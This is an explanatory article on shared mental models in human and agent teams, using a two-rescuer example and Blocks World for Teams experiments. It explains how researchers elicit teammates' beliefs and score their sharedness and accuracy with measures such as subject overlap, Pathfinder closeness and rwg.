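# Shared Mental Models in Agent Teams: Measuring Whether Teammates' Beliefs Match, and What It Tells Us About Coordination

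## What a shared mental model is

A mental model is a person's or agent's internal representation of a system or situation, used to explain it and predict what will happen next. A shared mental model is the part of team members' mental models that overlaps, or is compatible enough, for them to predict one another's actions and adjust their own. Around 1990, psychologists began using the idea to explain how experienced crews work together with so little talking. Researchers have since applied it to software agents and to teams of people and agents.

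Two rescuers, Dana and Lee, are searching one floor of a building and can talk only by radio. Six rooms open off a corridor. Dana starts at room 1 and Lee at room 6, and they agree to search three rooms each. Dana finishes room 3 early, sees that room 4 is open, searches it, finds nobody and doesn't tell Lee. Lee comes out of room 5 and searches room 4 too.

Lee's belief that room 4 was unsearched was true when they entered the building and became false when Dana finished searching that room, without anyone lying or mishearing. *Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms: teammates who see a change update their mental models, while those who neither see it nor hear of it keep their old belief, which is now false. A discrepancy is a specific mismatch between teammates' beliefs, or between a belief and the truth.

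Lee's mental model includes which rooms have been searched, the layout of the floor, what the radio can do, how a room search works, and what Dana is likely to do next. Researchers sort such beliefs into taskwork models, which cover the task and the equipment, and teamwork models, which cover roles, teammates and how the team interacts. Lee's outdated belief about room 4 is a taskwork belief, but a difference in teamwork beliefs may well have caused it. Suppose Dana thinks that rescuers report only when they find someone, while Lee thinks that they report every room. Lee would then take her silence to mean that she has not searched room 4, whereas he would have asked her if he had known her habit.

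Teammates can also share a false belief. If both rescuers think the floor has six rooms and it has seven, they agree perfectly but leave a room unsearched. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) quotes an earlier paper on this point: "Similarity does not equal quality". Accuracy, or how close a mental model is to the truth or to an expert's model, is therefore separate from sharedness, or how closely teammates' models match.

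For most of the floor, the rescuers didn't need to exchange messages. Each worked towards the other and left the other's rooms alone, because each could predict what the other would do. This is called implicit coordination. *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* (2019) gives the example of a blind pass in basketball, where the passer relies on a prediction of where a teammate will be. The rescuers' coordination failed in room 4 because the prediction was based on an outdated belief.

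### From single operators to expert teams

Human-factors researchers first used the idea of a mental model to study how a single operator of a complex system estimates its state, picks a strategy and chooses a control action. Most later work borrows its definition from a 1986 review by Rouse and Morris. As Lim and Klein report it, a mental model is the mechanism by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states.

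Some researchers asked a team version of the question long before it had a name. *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, by Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, describes a 1952 study of B-29 bomber crews in training. Each airman took a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven crewmates, and members of the more effective crews scored better.

Cannon-Bowers and Salas extended the idea of mental models from individuals to teams in 1990, and developed it at length with Converse in a 1993 book chapter. They had seen that expert teams "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate" (from a later paper, quoted in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*). They proposed that teammates with similar knowledge explain a situation in the same way and so expect the same things to happen next, which lets each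 act on those expectations without asking. This should matter most when there is no time to talk.

The fullest account of the chapter's contents comes from Barnes (2009), in *An Examination of Team Search Patterns Over Time*. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse listed four models that a team may hold:

- an equipment model: how the equipment works, its limits and its likely failures
- a task model: procedures, strategies, likely contingencies and constraints from the environment
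- a team interaction model: roles, sources of information, channels of communication, and who depends on whom
- a team model: what teammates know, what they are good at, what they prefer and what they tend to do

Later researchers mostly group the first two as taskwork and the other two as teamwork. Some evidence supports this grouping. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), a laboratory study of 56 pairs of students flying a combat simulation, distinguished task models from team models in both its theory and its data.

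The 1993 definition, as Barnes reports it, describes knowledge structures that enable team members to form *accurate* explanations and expectations of the task, and so to coordinate and adapt. Under a strict reading, two rescuers who agree on a wrong floor plan have no shared mental model. Researchers who measure shared mental models have generally dropped this condition and scored accuracy separately. Lim and Klein, for instance, compared soldiers' models with those of their teammates, and then with an average of three army captains' models. Separate scores seem better because a trainer cannot tell from a combined score whether a team disagrees or is mistaken.

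### Construct or metaphor?

In the subtitle of *Team Mental Model*, Klimoski and Mohammed (1994) asked whether the concept is a construct or a metaphor, a question the field took years to answer. In psychology, a construct is a property that researchers can define and measure, even if they cannot observe it directly. A metaphor is only a way of talking. For example, saying that a good crew "thinks as one" redescribes its smooth coordination without explaining it. Klimoski and Mohammed saw renewed enthusiasm for something like a group mind and thought the concept needed critical work. They also preferred the name "team mental model", which many later studies use to mean a shared mental model.

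Stout and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which pairs of people had to destroy incoming threats with limited resources. Under heavy workload, they passed resources to each other without being asked. Two of the experimenters later attributed this to shared mental models, but that was an assumption, because the evidence for the models was the same coordination that the models were supposed to explain. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure teammates' beliefs separately from how well they coordinate. In their literature review, Stout and colleagues found three studies that had tried to measure shared mental models and relate them to performance.

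That shortage did not last. *Metaphor no more*, a review of fifteen years of research, describes many more studies that measured team mental models directly, using a variety of methods and designs. Researchers can therefore treat the idea as a construct. It is much less clear whether all those methods measure the *same* construct, partly because they vary so much, though the review presents that variety as a strength.

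Measuring a team's knowledge is also difficult because a team has no single mind to examine. *Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a cockpit in which the pilot knows of a threat at point A and the co-pilot knows of one at point B. Between them they know of both threats, but if the co-pilot is too deferential to speak, the crew may fly straight to point B, as if it knew only of the threat at A. The paper calls adding up members' knowledge the collective approach, and contrasts it with a holistic approach that would look for the knowledge a team reveals in its actions. Research up to that time had been almost entirely collective, so its scores describe the members' beliefs but not what the team does with them.

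### What "shared" can mean

"Share" can mean to hold in common, as with a belief, or to divide up, as with a dessert. Cooke and colleagues blame this ambiguity for a good deal of confusion. In Barnes's summary, Klimoski and Mohammed described a range of possibilities, from members having identical models, through partly overlapping models, to members dividing the knowledge among themselves with no overlap.

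A fourth possibility is that teammates' models are compatible, meaning that they differ but fit together. Stout and colleagues argue that this compatibility is what matters, and give the example of a pilot and a navigational flight officer in a fighter aircraft. The pilot does not need to know in detail how the radar works, because that is the officer's job, but does need to know when crucial information is missing from the radar scope, in order to supply it. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that people and AI agents on a team may know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. In that paper, an agent's "understanding" means only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, and does not imply human-like comprehension.

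Complete overlap in what teammates know is undesirable. A job usually goes to a team because it is too much for one person, and a team whose members all know the same things wastes most of its capacity.

Each of these meanings needs its own measurement, as an example from Cooke and colleagues shows. A pilot and a navigator take a ten-question multiple-choice test and give the same answer to six questions. The pilot gets four questions right, and the navigator gets those four and two more, so two of their six matching answers are wrong.

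If "shared" means identical, the score is 6 out of 10, counting matching wrong answers. The teammates' average accuracy is 50%. If "shared" means divided, the score is the number of questions that at least one teammate answers correctly, which is also 6 out of 10. It also matters whether the teammate whose job requires an answer is the one who knows it. If the odd-numbered questions belong to the pilot's job and the even-numbered ones to the navigator's, the pilot gets 2 of 5 right and the navigator 3 of 5, for an average of 50%.

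These figures are close together, but for another crew, the definition of "shared" could determine whether the score is the lowest possible or the highest. Suppose a crew divides the work so that the pilot gets every odd-numbered question right and every even-numbered one wrong, and the navigator does the reverse. They never give the same answer, so their similarity is 0%, and their average accuracy is 50%. But together they cover all ten questions, and each has fully mastered their own job, so both scores for divided knowledge are 100%.

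To measure partial overlap, the measurer first decides which questions both members should be able to answer, then checks whether their answers agree. Comparing answers about the task may not show whether models are compatible. It makes more sense to ask each member what the teammate will do or need next, and to compare that prediction with what the teammate says or does.

### Neighbouring ideas

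Four related terms turn up in the same literature, and writers do not always keep them apart.

Common ground is the mutual understanding that partners build and repair during a conversation. A shared mental model can also form that way, but it can come from common training too, before the teammates communicate.

In logic and game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This requires much more than matching beliefs. For example, Dana and Lee might both know that room 4 is clear while neither knows that the other knows.

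Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen soon. In *Team Cognition*, Mohammed, Hamilton and colleagues reserve "team situation awareness" for shared knowledge of current and future events, and "team mental model" for an organised understanding of taskwork and teamwork. By these definitions, Lee's stale belief is a failure of situation awareness, while his knowledge of how to search a room is part of his mental model. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, like others who study agents and dialogue, count both as parts of the mental model.

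In a transactive memory system, members hold different knowledge and also know who knows what. This is closest to "shared" in the sense of divided among the members.

### What a measurer has to decide

In *Reflections on shared cognition*, Cannon-Bowers and Salas (2001) returned to their idea after a decade and listed four open questions: what must be shared, what "shared" means, how to measure it, and which outcomes to expect from it. Anyone measuring a team has to answer all four and also decide when to measure.

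The choice of which beliefs to compare can determine the agreement score. Suppose a researcher stops the rescuers as Lee leaves room 5 and asks both of them, for each room, whether anyone has searched it. They agree on five rooms out of six, or 83%. If the researcher adds twenty questions about the layout and equipment, and they agree on all of them, the score rises to 25 out of 26, or 96%, even though the rescuers are as badly coordinated as before.

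The next step is elicitation, the procedure that draws out the beliefs. It may be a questionnaire, a rating task or a query to an agent's memory. Lim and Klein had soldiers rate how closely each pair of 14 statements was related, which takes 91 ratings per model. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, point out that such ratings can show how a person's knowledge is organised, whereas agree-or-disagree scales record only its level. Neither is practical during a search in a smoky corridor. A direct question is quicker, but asking Lee whether anyone has searched room 4 may well prompt him to radio Dana, which would remove the discrepancy the researcher is trying to measure.

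The scoring rule has to follow from what "shared" means. In a team of three or more, the measurer also has to combine the members' scores, and Cooke and colleagues warn that an average may not describe anyone on the team.

Timing matters most for beliefs that change quickly. The rescuers agree on all six rooms before they go in, and again after they compare notes outside. A researcher who measures only at those two points will record a perfect match both times and miss the few minutes when a mismatch caused harm. Stopping the task repeatedly to measure beliefs would catch the mismatch, but would also disrupt the work.

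Finally, the score needs to be compared with team process, which is how the members work together, or team performance, which is how well the team meets its goal. The choice of performance measure also matters. Room 4 was empty both times, so Lee's stale belief would not affect the number of people rescued, but it would affect the time taken to clear the floor.

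## Choosing which beliefs to compare, and defining the score

Adding easy questions raised the rescuers' agreement score without changing anything they believed. No formula can prevent this, but a good definition requires the measurer to state which questions the score covers. *Shared mental models* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen, 2011) gives such a definition for both software agents and people. The definition starts from a fixed set of questions, Q, which represents what the team needs its mental models for. The measurer answers each question from each member's mental model and compares the answers.

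People answer Q as a questionnaire, but a question about room 4 might prompt Lee to radio Dana. With a software agent, a program can avoid this by looking up the answers in the agent's memory.

### Subject overlap and agreement

The definition uses two quantities. Subject overlap (SO) is the share of the questions in Q that all the compared models can answer, whether or not the answers match. Agreement (Agr) is the extent to which the models give the same answers. A follow-up by Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, restates how they fit together. A model M is shared to extent θ by a set of agents, with respect to Q, if each agent A has a mental model M_A that meets two conditions:

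1. SO(M, M_A, Q) = 1
2. Agr(M, M_A, Q) ≥ θ

M and the agent's model must both yield an answer to every question, and their agreement must be at least θ, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose two agents are working in Blocks World for Teams (BW4T), a simulated task in which agents search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. There are ten rooms, each with one block at the start, and Q covers what colour of block, if any, is in each room now. Both agents have visited six of the rooms, and they give the same answer for four of those. Each agent has since removed the block from one of the other two rooms, and its teammate still believes that block is there. Agent 1 alone has visited two of the remaining four rooms, and neither agent has visited the other two.

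Subject overlap is 6/10, or 0.60. Agreement depends on what the measurer does with the four questions that one or both agents cannot answer:

| Rule for unanswered questions | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| Count them as mismatches | 4/10 | 0.40 |
| Count them as matches if neither agent can answer | (4 + 2)/10 | 0.60 |

Leaving out rooms that one or both agents have not visited can give a high score to a team that knows very little. Two agents who have visited only one room in common, and agree about it, would score 1. Counting these rooms as mismatches avoids this, but treats ignorance and contradiction alike, and the two need different remedies. Agent 2 knows that it has not visited a room and can ask about it, whereas an agent with an outdated belief has no reason to ask. The third rule is reasonable when ignorance affects what agents do, because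 both agents will treat the two unvisited rooms as places still to search, and in that respect their models match.

I would be wrong to call any of these the correct rule.

It is safest to report subject overlap and agreement on answered questions separately. Readers can still multiply the two to get the stricter score (0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40).

The 2010 definition avoids the choice by requiring a subject overlap of 1, so these agents have no shared mental model to any extent with respect to the full set of ten questions. The reasoning is that Q should contain only questions that matter to the team, so every member should be able to answer all of them. Someone measuring the team could cut Q to the six rooms that both agents have visited, and the same beliefs would then score 0.67, but they would be choosing the questions by looking at the answers.

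The definition also compares each agent with M rather than with the other agent, so the result depends on what M is. If M is agent 1's own model, agent 1 matches it on all six questions and agent 2 on four, so M is shared to extent 0.67. If M is the true state of the rooms, each agent is wrong about one room and matches M on the other five, so M is shared to extent 0.83. The second figure measures accuracy, although the formula is the same. Anyone who reports θ should therefore say what M was.

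### How the wording of a question changes the score

Some questions have several answers at once, such as which rooms contain a red block. Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016), in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*, use a simplified version of the measure that gives partial credit for these. The workshop volume edited by Cranefield, Mahmoud and colleagues (2016), *Pre-Proceedings of COIN@AAMAS 2016 and CARE@AAMAS 2016*, prints their formula, which in plain notation is:

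Agreement = (1/|Q|) × Σ ( |∩ ans(m, q)| / |∪ ans(m, q)| )

For each question q, the formula divides the number of answers that all the models m give by the number of distinct answers that at least one of them gives. It then averages these fractions over all the questions.

Suppose agent 1 believes that rooms A1 and B2 contain red blocks, while agent 2 believes that A1 and C3 do. They share one of three answers, so the question scores 0.33. If a third agent has no belief about red blocks, the score drops to 0, however well the first two match. A question that nobody can answer also scores 0, so this formula gives 0.40 in the ten-room example.

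We could replace the red-block question with nine yes-or-no questions, one for each room on a nine-room map. If each agent answers "no" for every room it doesn't list, the original two agents agree about seven of the nine rooms, and their score rises from 0.33 to 0.78. For six of those seven rooms, they agree that there is no red block, which may be of little use to a team looking for one.

Detailed questions can also lower a score. *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* reports a subject overlap of 3 out of 36 queries (8.33%) for agents that achieved their goal of all knowing where three survivors were. A percentage like this is hard to interpret without the list of questions.

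### Weighting the components

A plain average treats every question as equally important. Jonker and colleagues point out that a firefighter does not need to know the details of the injuries that an ambulance crew is treating. Their follow-up paper therefore divides a team mental model into components and scores each one separately. The components include the state of the world, the agents (including what they can do and what they intend), and the organisation (the task, the roles, and who should tell whom what). Components can have their own parts, and an agent's model of a teammate may include what it thinks the teammate believes about the team.

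For a component without parts, the score is the largest θ to which the agents share it. For anything made of parts, it is a weighted sum:

Sharedness = Σ (weight of part × sharedness of part), where the weights add up to 1.

The choice of weights can determine which of two teams has the higher sharedness score. Suppose team A scores 0.9 on world state and 0.5 on intentions, while team B scores 0.5 on world state and 0.9 on intentions. With a weight of 0.7 on world state and 0.3 on intentions, team A's sharedness is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and team B's is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. With the weights reversed, team A gets 0.62 and team B gets 0.78.

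A weighted sum also lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. Under the first weights, a team that scores 0.78 on both components gets the same total as the team with 0.9 and 0.5, even if the second team's agents keep heading for the same block because they don't know one another's intentions.

### The four-team pilot

Jonker and colleagues ran a pilot experiment in BW4T to see whether the importance of a component depends on the situation. Nine rooms, in three rows of three, held 22 blocks. Three agents had to deliver six blocks in a given colour order. Agents could see a block only from inside its room, could not see each other, and could not enter an occupied room.

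The first target sequence repeated two colours (red, white, white, yellow, dark blue, dark blue), and the second had six different colours (red, white, yellow, dark blue, orange, light green). All the agents ran versions of one program, which could in principle complete the task alone. They told the truth and believed whatever they heard. The four teams differed in what their agents broadcast. World information included the locations and colours of blocks, and an intention was a message that the sender was going to deliver a particular block.

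| Team | What agents broadcast | Time with repeated colours | Time with six different colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Slowest | Similar to B and C |
| B | World information | Somewhat faster than A | No faster than A |
| C | Intentions | Similar to B | No faster than A |
| D | Both | Fastest | Fastest |

Jonker and colleagues suggest that duplicated effort may explain the difference between the sequences. If two agents each fetch a white block, the second block is wasted unless the sequence needs two. This can't be the whole explanation, because team C's agents announced which block they were going for and still did no better than team A on the second sequence.

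The clearest result is that sharing both kinds of information worked better than sharing only one. The evidence that a component's importance depends on the situation is weaker, because it rests on a modest advantage for teams B and C that appeared with one sequence but not the other. The paper reports neither the number of runs nor a significance test, so the difference could be due to chance. The pilot also used a single layout of rooms and one basic agent program.

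A bigger limitation is that Jonker and colleagues never computed the teams' sharedness, leaving the calculation and the exact questions in Q to future work. The pilot therefore compares what agents told one another, not what they believed in common. Agents can form matching beliefs without communicating, by visiting the same rooms, and can disagree despite constant communication while a message is out of date.

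The results for six different colours also fit poorly with a weighted sum. Suppose, for simplicity, that a team scores 1 on a component that its agents broadcast and 0 on one that they don't. Team A then has a sharedness of 0, team D has 1, and the scores of B and C are the two weights. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one of B and C must score 0.5 or more and should be faster than A if sharedness goes with speed, but neither was. Taking the lower of the two component scores would fit better, because it gives A, B and C a score of 0 and D a score of 1. Jonker and colleagues consider whether a team needs both components or whether either one will do, and they expect the right way of combining scores to vary with the situation. They used a weighted sum because it was enough for their case study.

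### Do intentions matter more than world knowledge?

Later BW4T experiments compared how much each of the two components helps a team, and at first the results conflicted. In *Measuring sharedness of mental models and its relation to team performance*, Harbers, van Riemsdijk and Jonker (2012) extended the measure so they could apply it to running teams of agents. Singh and colleagues report that teams in that study improved more when agents communicated intentions than when they communicated world knowledge. A 2014 study by Wei, Hindriks and Jonker found the opposite, although it did not measure sharedness.

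*Communication in Human-Agent Teams for Tasks with Joint Action* (Li, Sun and Miller, 2016) made the agents depend on each other more by adding heavy blocks, which an agent could take out of a room only while a teammate held the door. Pairs of agents shared either almost nothing, only beliefs, only goals, or both beliefs and goals on three maps, with 30 runs for each combination. Sharing beliefs saved little time on any map. Sharing goals saved much more on the map designed around cooperation, and adding beliefs to goals brought only a small further gain. Li and colleagues attributed the benefit mainly to less duplicated work, because once an agent had announced that it was delivering a block, its teammate could move on to the next one.

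That explanation raises a classification problem. In this experiment, the message that an agent is *holding* a blue block counts as a belief, while the message that it is *delivering* one counts as a goal, though both tell a teammate that somebody has found a blue block. Singh and colleagues treat delivery as an intention on the grounds that an agent that has delivered a block has finished one goal and may adopt another. But a delivery is also a fact about the world, and counting that message as a belief instead could change which component appears to help more.

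Singh and colleagues did the most to explain the conflict, varying how much the agents depended on one another across 1,440 runs. In their sequential task, one agent or pair delivered the first three blocks and another delivered the last three. In the reciprocal task, the two sides took turns. In the team task, agents could deliver blocks in any order but had to lift the heavy ones together.

For two agents on the sequential task, world knowledge helped significantly more than intentions. Each agent had its own blocks to find, so the two were unlikely to compete for one, and knowing where a block was could save a search. With four agents, that advantage disappeared. Each half of the sequence belonged to a pair, whose members could go after the same block unless they knew each other's plans. On the team task, intentions helped more for both team sizes, and the difference was statistically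 significant in all but two of the combinations tested.

So intentions seem to matter most where agents can duplicate each other's work or have to act together, and world knowledge matters most where they work separately but can still pass on useful facts. This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Singh and colleagues note that their four-agent results on the sequential task differ from those of Wei and colleagues, and suggest that the difference may come from the rules by which agents use the information. Those rules visibly affected their own results. In larger teams, several agents often went after the same block when told its location, and some teams that exchanged more messages finished later.

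### Writing the questions and setting the weights

The easiest way to find questions that matter is to start from the decisions team members make, and ask which beliefs would change them. The rules that Singh and colleagues gave their agents can be turned into questions almost directly:

| Decision | Question for Q | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Which room to search | Which rooms has someone already searched? | World state |
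| Which room to search | Which room is each teammate heading for? | Intentions |
| Which colour to look for | Which of the required colours has someone found or picked up? | World state |
| Which block to collect | Which block does each teammate plan to collect? | Intentions |

Jonker and colleagues leave out questions about components that the agents cannot use, and about those on which all members are certain to have the same model. In their pilot, the agents could not reason about one another's capabilities, so questions about capabilities would have been irrelevant to performance. Every agent knew that the team had three members, so a question about team size would only have raised the score.

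The measurer also has to decide who should be able to answer each question. In *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork*, Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk say that experts in the team's work should decide this. In one of their examples, intentions must be at least 90% shared among all members, but only the two leaders need to know what the others can do. For a team that may lose members, they suggest requiring a minimum number of members to know each critical piece of information. An average over the whole team would hide a failure to meet either requirement, so it is better to score the relevant pairs or subgroups separately.

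Weights are harder to justify. The structure of the task gives some guidance. For example, intentions deserve more weight when two agents can go after the same block than when each has its own. A pilot can also help, but the real test then needs fresh runs. If someone adjusts the weights until sharedness tracks completion time, those same runs can't be used as evidence that sharedness predicts completion time. Without a good reason to prefer one component, equal weights are a reasonable default, as long as the component scores are reported alongside the total. Recomputing the total with other plausible weights also helps, because it shows whether the teams keep the same ranking.

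Every team in the comparison should be scored on the same beliefs and in the same way. Singh and colleagues gave world knowledge and intentions a weight of 0.5 each, but where they measured only one component, they gave it a weight of 1 and asked only the questions about it. A team that exchanges only intentions can then score high even if its members know nothing about what the others have found. That score is not comparable with one that covers both components.

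Before the first run, the measurer should write down the questions, the form of the answers, how to treat "don't know", which model or models to compare, and the weights. If a question later turns out ambiguous, the measurer can drop it for all teams and report the score with and without it.

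## Measuring shared mental models in human teams

Dana has to express her beliefs for researchers to measure them, because they can't look them up the way a program looks up an agent's. How she expresses them limits what any later score can show. If she only rates how important radio reports are, no score based on those ratings can show whether she thinks a report should come before or after she marks the door.

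Most studies of human teams follow similar steps. The researcher analyses the task, chooses concepts to ask about, elicits each member's model, works out its structure (how the member connects the concepts), and turns the individual models into a team score. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus coded the methods of 23 studies, and about half reported no attempt to represent structure.

### From the task to a list of concepts

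A task analysis establishes what team members have to do, which decisions they face and what they need from one another. In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (2010), Resick, Murase and colleagues had teams of four students run a city in the computer game SimCity. The researchers read the game's guidebook, played it and interviewed people who knew it, and from this they identified four jobs, including city planner and financial officer, and ten key decisions, such as cutting taxes, rezoning land and building power plants. Every measure in the study used those ten decisions as its concepts.

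The list of concepts has to be short because participants rate every pair. For n concepts, that takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, which is 45 for ten concepts, 190 for twenty and 435 for thirty. The *Pathfinder Quick Guide*, written for users of a program that analyses such ratings, puts the practical limit at 20 to 30 terms.

Members could also name their own concepts. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* (2012) describes the trade-off. Members' own concepts may be closer to how they think, but if Dana and Lee name different ones, their models are hard to compare. A reasonable compromise is to draw the concepts from interviews with other people who do the same job and give every team the same list. The list should not include near-synonyms. If it has both "radio" and "radio contact", everyone will rate the pair as closely related, and agreement will rise for the same reason it rose when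 the rescuers answered easy questions about the floor plan.

### Getting members to express their beliefs

For pairwise relatedness ratings, each member rates every pair of concepts in a grid, for example from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). The ratings show which concepts a person associates, but not why. Dana and Lee could both give a 7 to "radio report" and "choose the next room", although Dana chooses a room and then announces it, while Lee waits for a report before choosing. Causal mapping adds direction by having members rate how far A increases or decreases B and, separately, how far B increases or decreases A, which doubles the number of ratings.

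Boredom is a risk with either grid. Pathfinder Networks' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a check for it, called coherence. Two concepts that a person rates as closely related should usually have similar relationships with all the other concepts. A coherence below 0.15 may mean that the rater did not take the task seriously or did not understand the concepts. The Pathfinder program also offers a format in which people move terms towards or away from a term in the middle of the screen. Its makers expected this format to be faster. It wasn't, but experts tend to prefer it.

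Concept mapping is quicker. In one common version, members put the concepts in the order the steps should happen, which suits procedures but forces a single sequence even on people who do two things at once. A concept map also doesn't show how strongly a member connects two steps.

In card sorting, each card describes an incident, and team members sort the cards into piles that make sense to them. Sorting twenty cards places all 190 pairs either together or apart, so nobody has to rate each pair. The piles don't show the order of events or how similar two cards in the same pile are.

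In free description, team members talk or write about the task in their own words, and a coder extracts the concepts and the links between them. This is the best way to discover a belief that the researcher didn't think to ask about, but it takes the most work. It also depends on the coder's judgement, so at least two people should code some of the material independently. Omissions are hard to interpret. If Lee never mentions the radio, he may consider it unimportant or too obvious to mention.

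Simple rating scales and rankings are the easiest measures to use. Members either rate the importance of each concept on its own or put the concepts in order of priority. Ranking makes members choose between concepts, whereas rating lets them call every concept very important. Neither method shows how a member connects one concept with another.

Measuring beliefs about teammates sometimes requires comparing how each person describes a teammate with how that teammate describes themselves. Bedwell (2019) did this in *Adaptive Team Performance* by asking members of small teams to complete a 20-item personality questionnaire about themselves and about each teammate. This tests whether members know one another, which comparing their beliefs about the task cannot do.

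### Scoring how far two models match

A grid of ratings contains many middling numbers. Pathfinder reduces it to a network of the strongest connections, in three steps:

1. It converts relatedness into distance. On a scale from 1 to 7, the distance is 8 minus the rating.
2. It compares the direct distance between two concepts with every indirect route between them. Under the usual settings, a route can have any number of steps, and its length is that of its longest single step.
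3. It removes the direct link if an indirect route is shorter.

Suppose Dana rates "search the room" and "mark the door" at 6, "mark the door" and "radio the result" at 5, and "search the room" and "radio the result" at 3. The distances are 2, 3 and 5. The longest step on the route from "search the room" to "radio the result" through "mark the door" is 3, which is less than the direct distance of 5, so Pathfinder removes the direct link. According to *Pathfinder 9.0*, the program's documentation, these settings give the fewest links. They also suit ratings well because the result depends only on the order of the ratings, so there is no need to assume that the gap between 2 and 3 equals the gap between 5 and 6.

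The best-known score for comparing two such networks is C, for closeness. For each concept, it divides the number of neighbours that the concept has in both networks by the number it has in at least one of them. C is the average of these fractions. Suppose Lee's network has the links 1-2, 2-3 and 3-4, and Dana's has 1-2, 2-3 and 2-4:

| Concept | Lee's neighbours | Dana's neighbours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
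| 1. Search the room | 2 | 2 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2. Mark the door | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3. Radio the result | 2, 4 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 4. Choose the next room | 3 | 2 | 0/2 = 0.00 |

C = (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50 + 0.00)/4 = 0.54

The individual rows may be more useful than the average. Lee connects the choice of the next room with radio reports, while Dana connects it with marks on doors, a difference that could send them both into room 4.

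The name C causes some confusion. Pathfinder Networks explains that Goldsmith and colleagues devised closeness, but nobody has worked out how it is distributed by chance. The current program therefore reports a different score, S, which is the number of links in both networks divided by the number in at least one. Here S is 2/4, or 0.50. In the program's output, "C" is the number of shared links, which is 2. Researchers who report "Pathfinder C" should specify which measure they mean.

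S is useful because the program can compare it with chance. Four concepts allow only six links, and two random networks with three links each will share at least two links half the time. The rescuers' 0.50 is therefore no evidence that they think alike. With ten concepts and 45 possible links, the same score would be much less likely to occur by chance.

Researchers can also compare the ratings directly, without using networks. A Pearson correlation shows whether two people's ratings rise and fall together. Euclidean distance, √Σ(x − y)², shows how far apart they are. If Dana's ratings are (1, 2, 3) and Lee's are (3, 4, 5), the correlation is 1, but the distance is √(4 + 4 + 4) = 3.46. Ratings can also be close but negatively correlated, as with (3, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 3), which are 1.41 apart and have a correlation of −0.5.

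The right score depends on what the numbers represent. If they are relatedness ratings, Lee may just prefer the upper half of the scale, and there is good reason to ignore a constant two-point gap. If they are estimates of the minutes needed to search three rooms, the same gap is a serious disagreement.

Many papers report a "QAP correlation", named after the quadratic assignment procedure. This is an ordinary Pearson correlation with a different significance test. Rating every pair of ten concepts gives 45 ratings, but they aren't independent, because each concept appears in nine of them. The procedure therefore shuffles the concept labels in one person's grid many times and checks how often a shuffled grid matches the other person's as well as the real one does.

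Other kinds of data need their own scores, all of them simple:

| Data | Score | Dana and Lee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal ratings from −3 to +3 | Distance ratio: sum of absolute differences ÷ largest possible sum | (3, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 2) | 5/18 = 0.28 |
| Steps in order | Links in common, in the same direction | A→B→C→D and B→C→A→D | 1 of 3 |
| Priorities | Spearman correlation: 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank | Same four items, top two swapped | 0.80 |
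| Card piles | Share of card pairs that both members put together or both keep apart | {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 3/6 = 0.50 |

A distance ratio of 0 means the two maps are identical, so a *lower* score means more sharedness, as with Euclidean distance. Because the ratio divides by the largest possible difference, researchers can use it to compare scores from questionnaires of different lengths. Raw Euclidean distance doesn't allow this because it grows with the number of ratings. A two-point gap on every rating gives 3.46 for three ratings and 6.93 for twelve.

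For a single rating by several members, the usual score is within-group agreement:

rwg = 1 − (variance of the members' ratings ÷ variance expected from random answers)

If people choose at random among the A options on a scale, the expected variance is (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-point scale. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 have a variance of 0.33, so rwg = 1 − 0.33/2 = 0.83.

Random answers are a low benchmark for agreement. If nearly everyone in an organisation answers 4 or 5, three strangers will score about as well as three teammates. The version for questionnaires with several items, rwg(j), also rises with the number of items. It equals Jr/(Jr + 1 − r), where J is the number of items and r is one minus the ratio of the average item variance to the random variance. With r at 0.83, twenty items give an rwg(j) of 0.99.

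Most other scores compare two people at a time, and researchers usually average them over all the pairs in a team. Resick and colleagues averaged six values of C for each team of four. This average can hide a split within the team. If a team of four consists of two subgroups of two, with scores of 0.9 within each subgroup and 0.1 between members of different subgroups, its average is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1)/6 = 0.37, the same as for a team in which every pair scores 0.37. Reporting the lowest pair score as well would show the difference.

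### Accuracy, and what to do about experts

Researchers score accuracy by putting an expert through the same procedure and comparing each member's results with the expert's. In the SimCity study, three members of the research team who knew the game well each completed the measures alone, then met and resolved the differences between their answers. Resick and colleagues compared each player's network with this consensus and averaged the four players' results.

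Scoring accuracy against a single expert model ties it to sharedness, because members who all match the expert must also match one another. Across the SimCity teams, accuracy and sharedness correlated at 0.37 for networks, 0.63 for priority rankings and 0.62 for importance ratings. Resick and colleagues concluded that their rankings and importance ratings did not separate the two well enough. They also acknowledged that using one consensus model does not allow for the possibility of several good ones.

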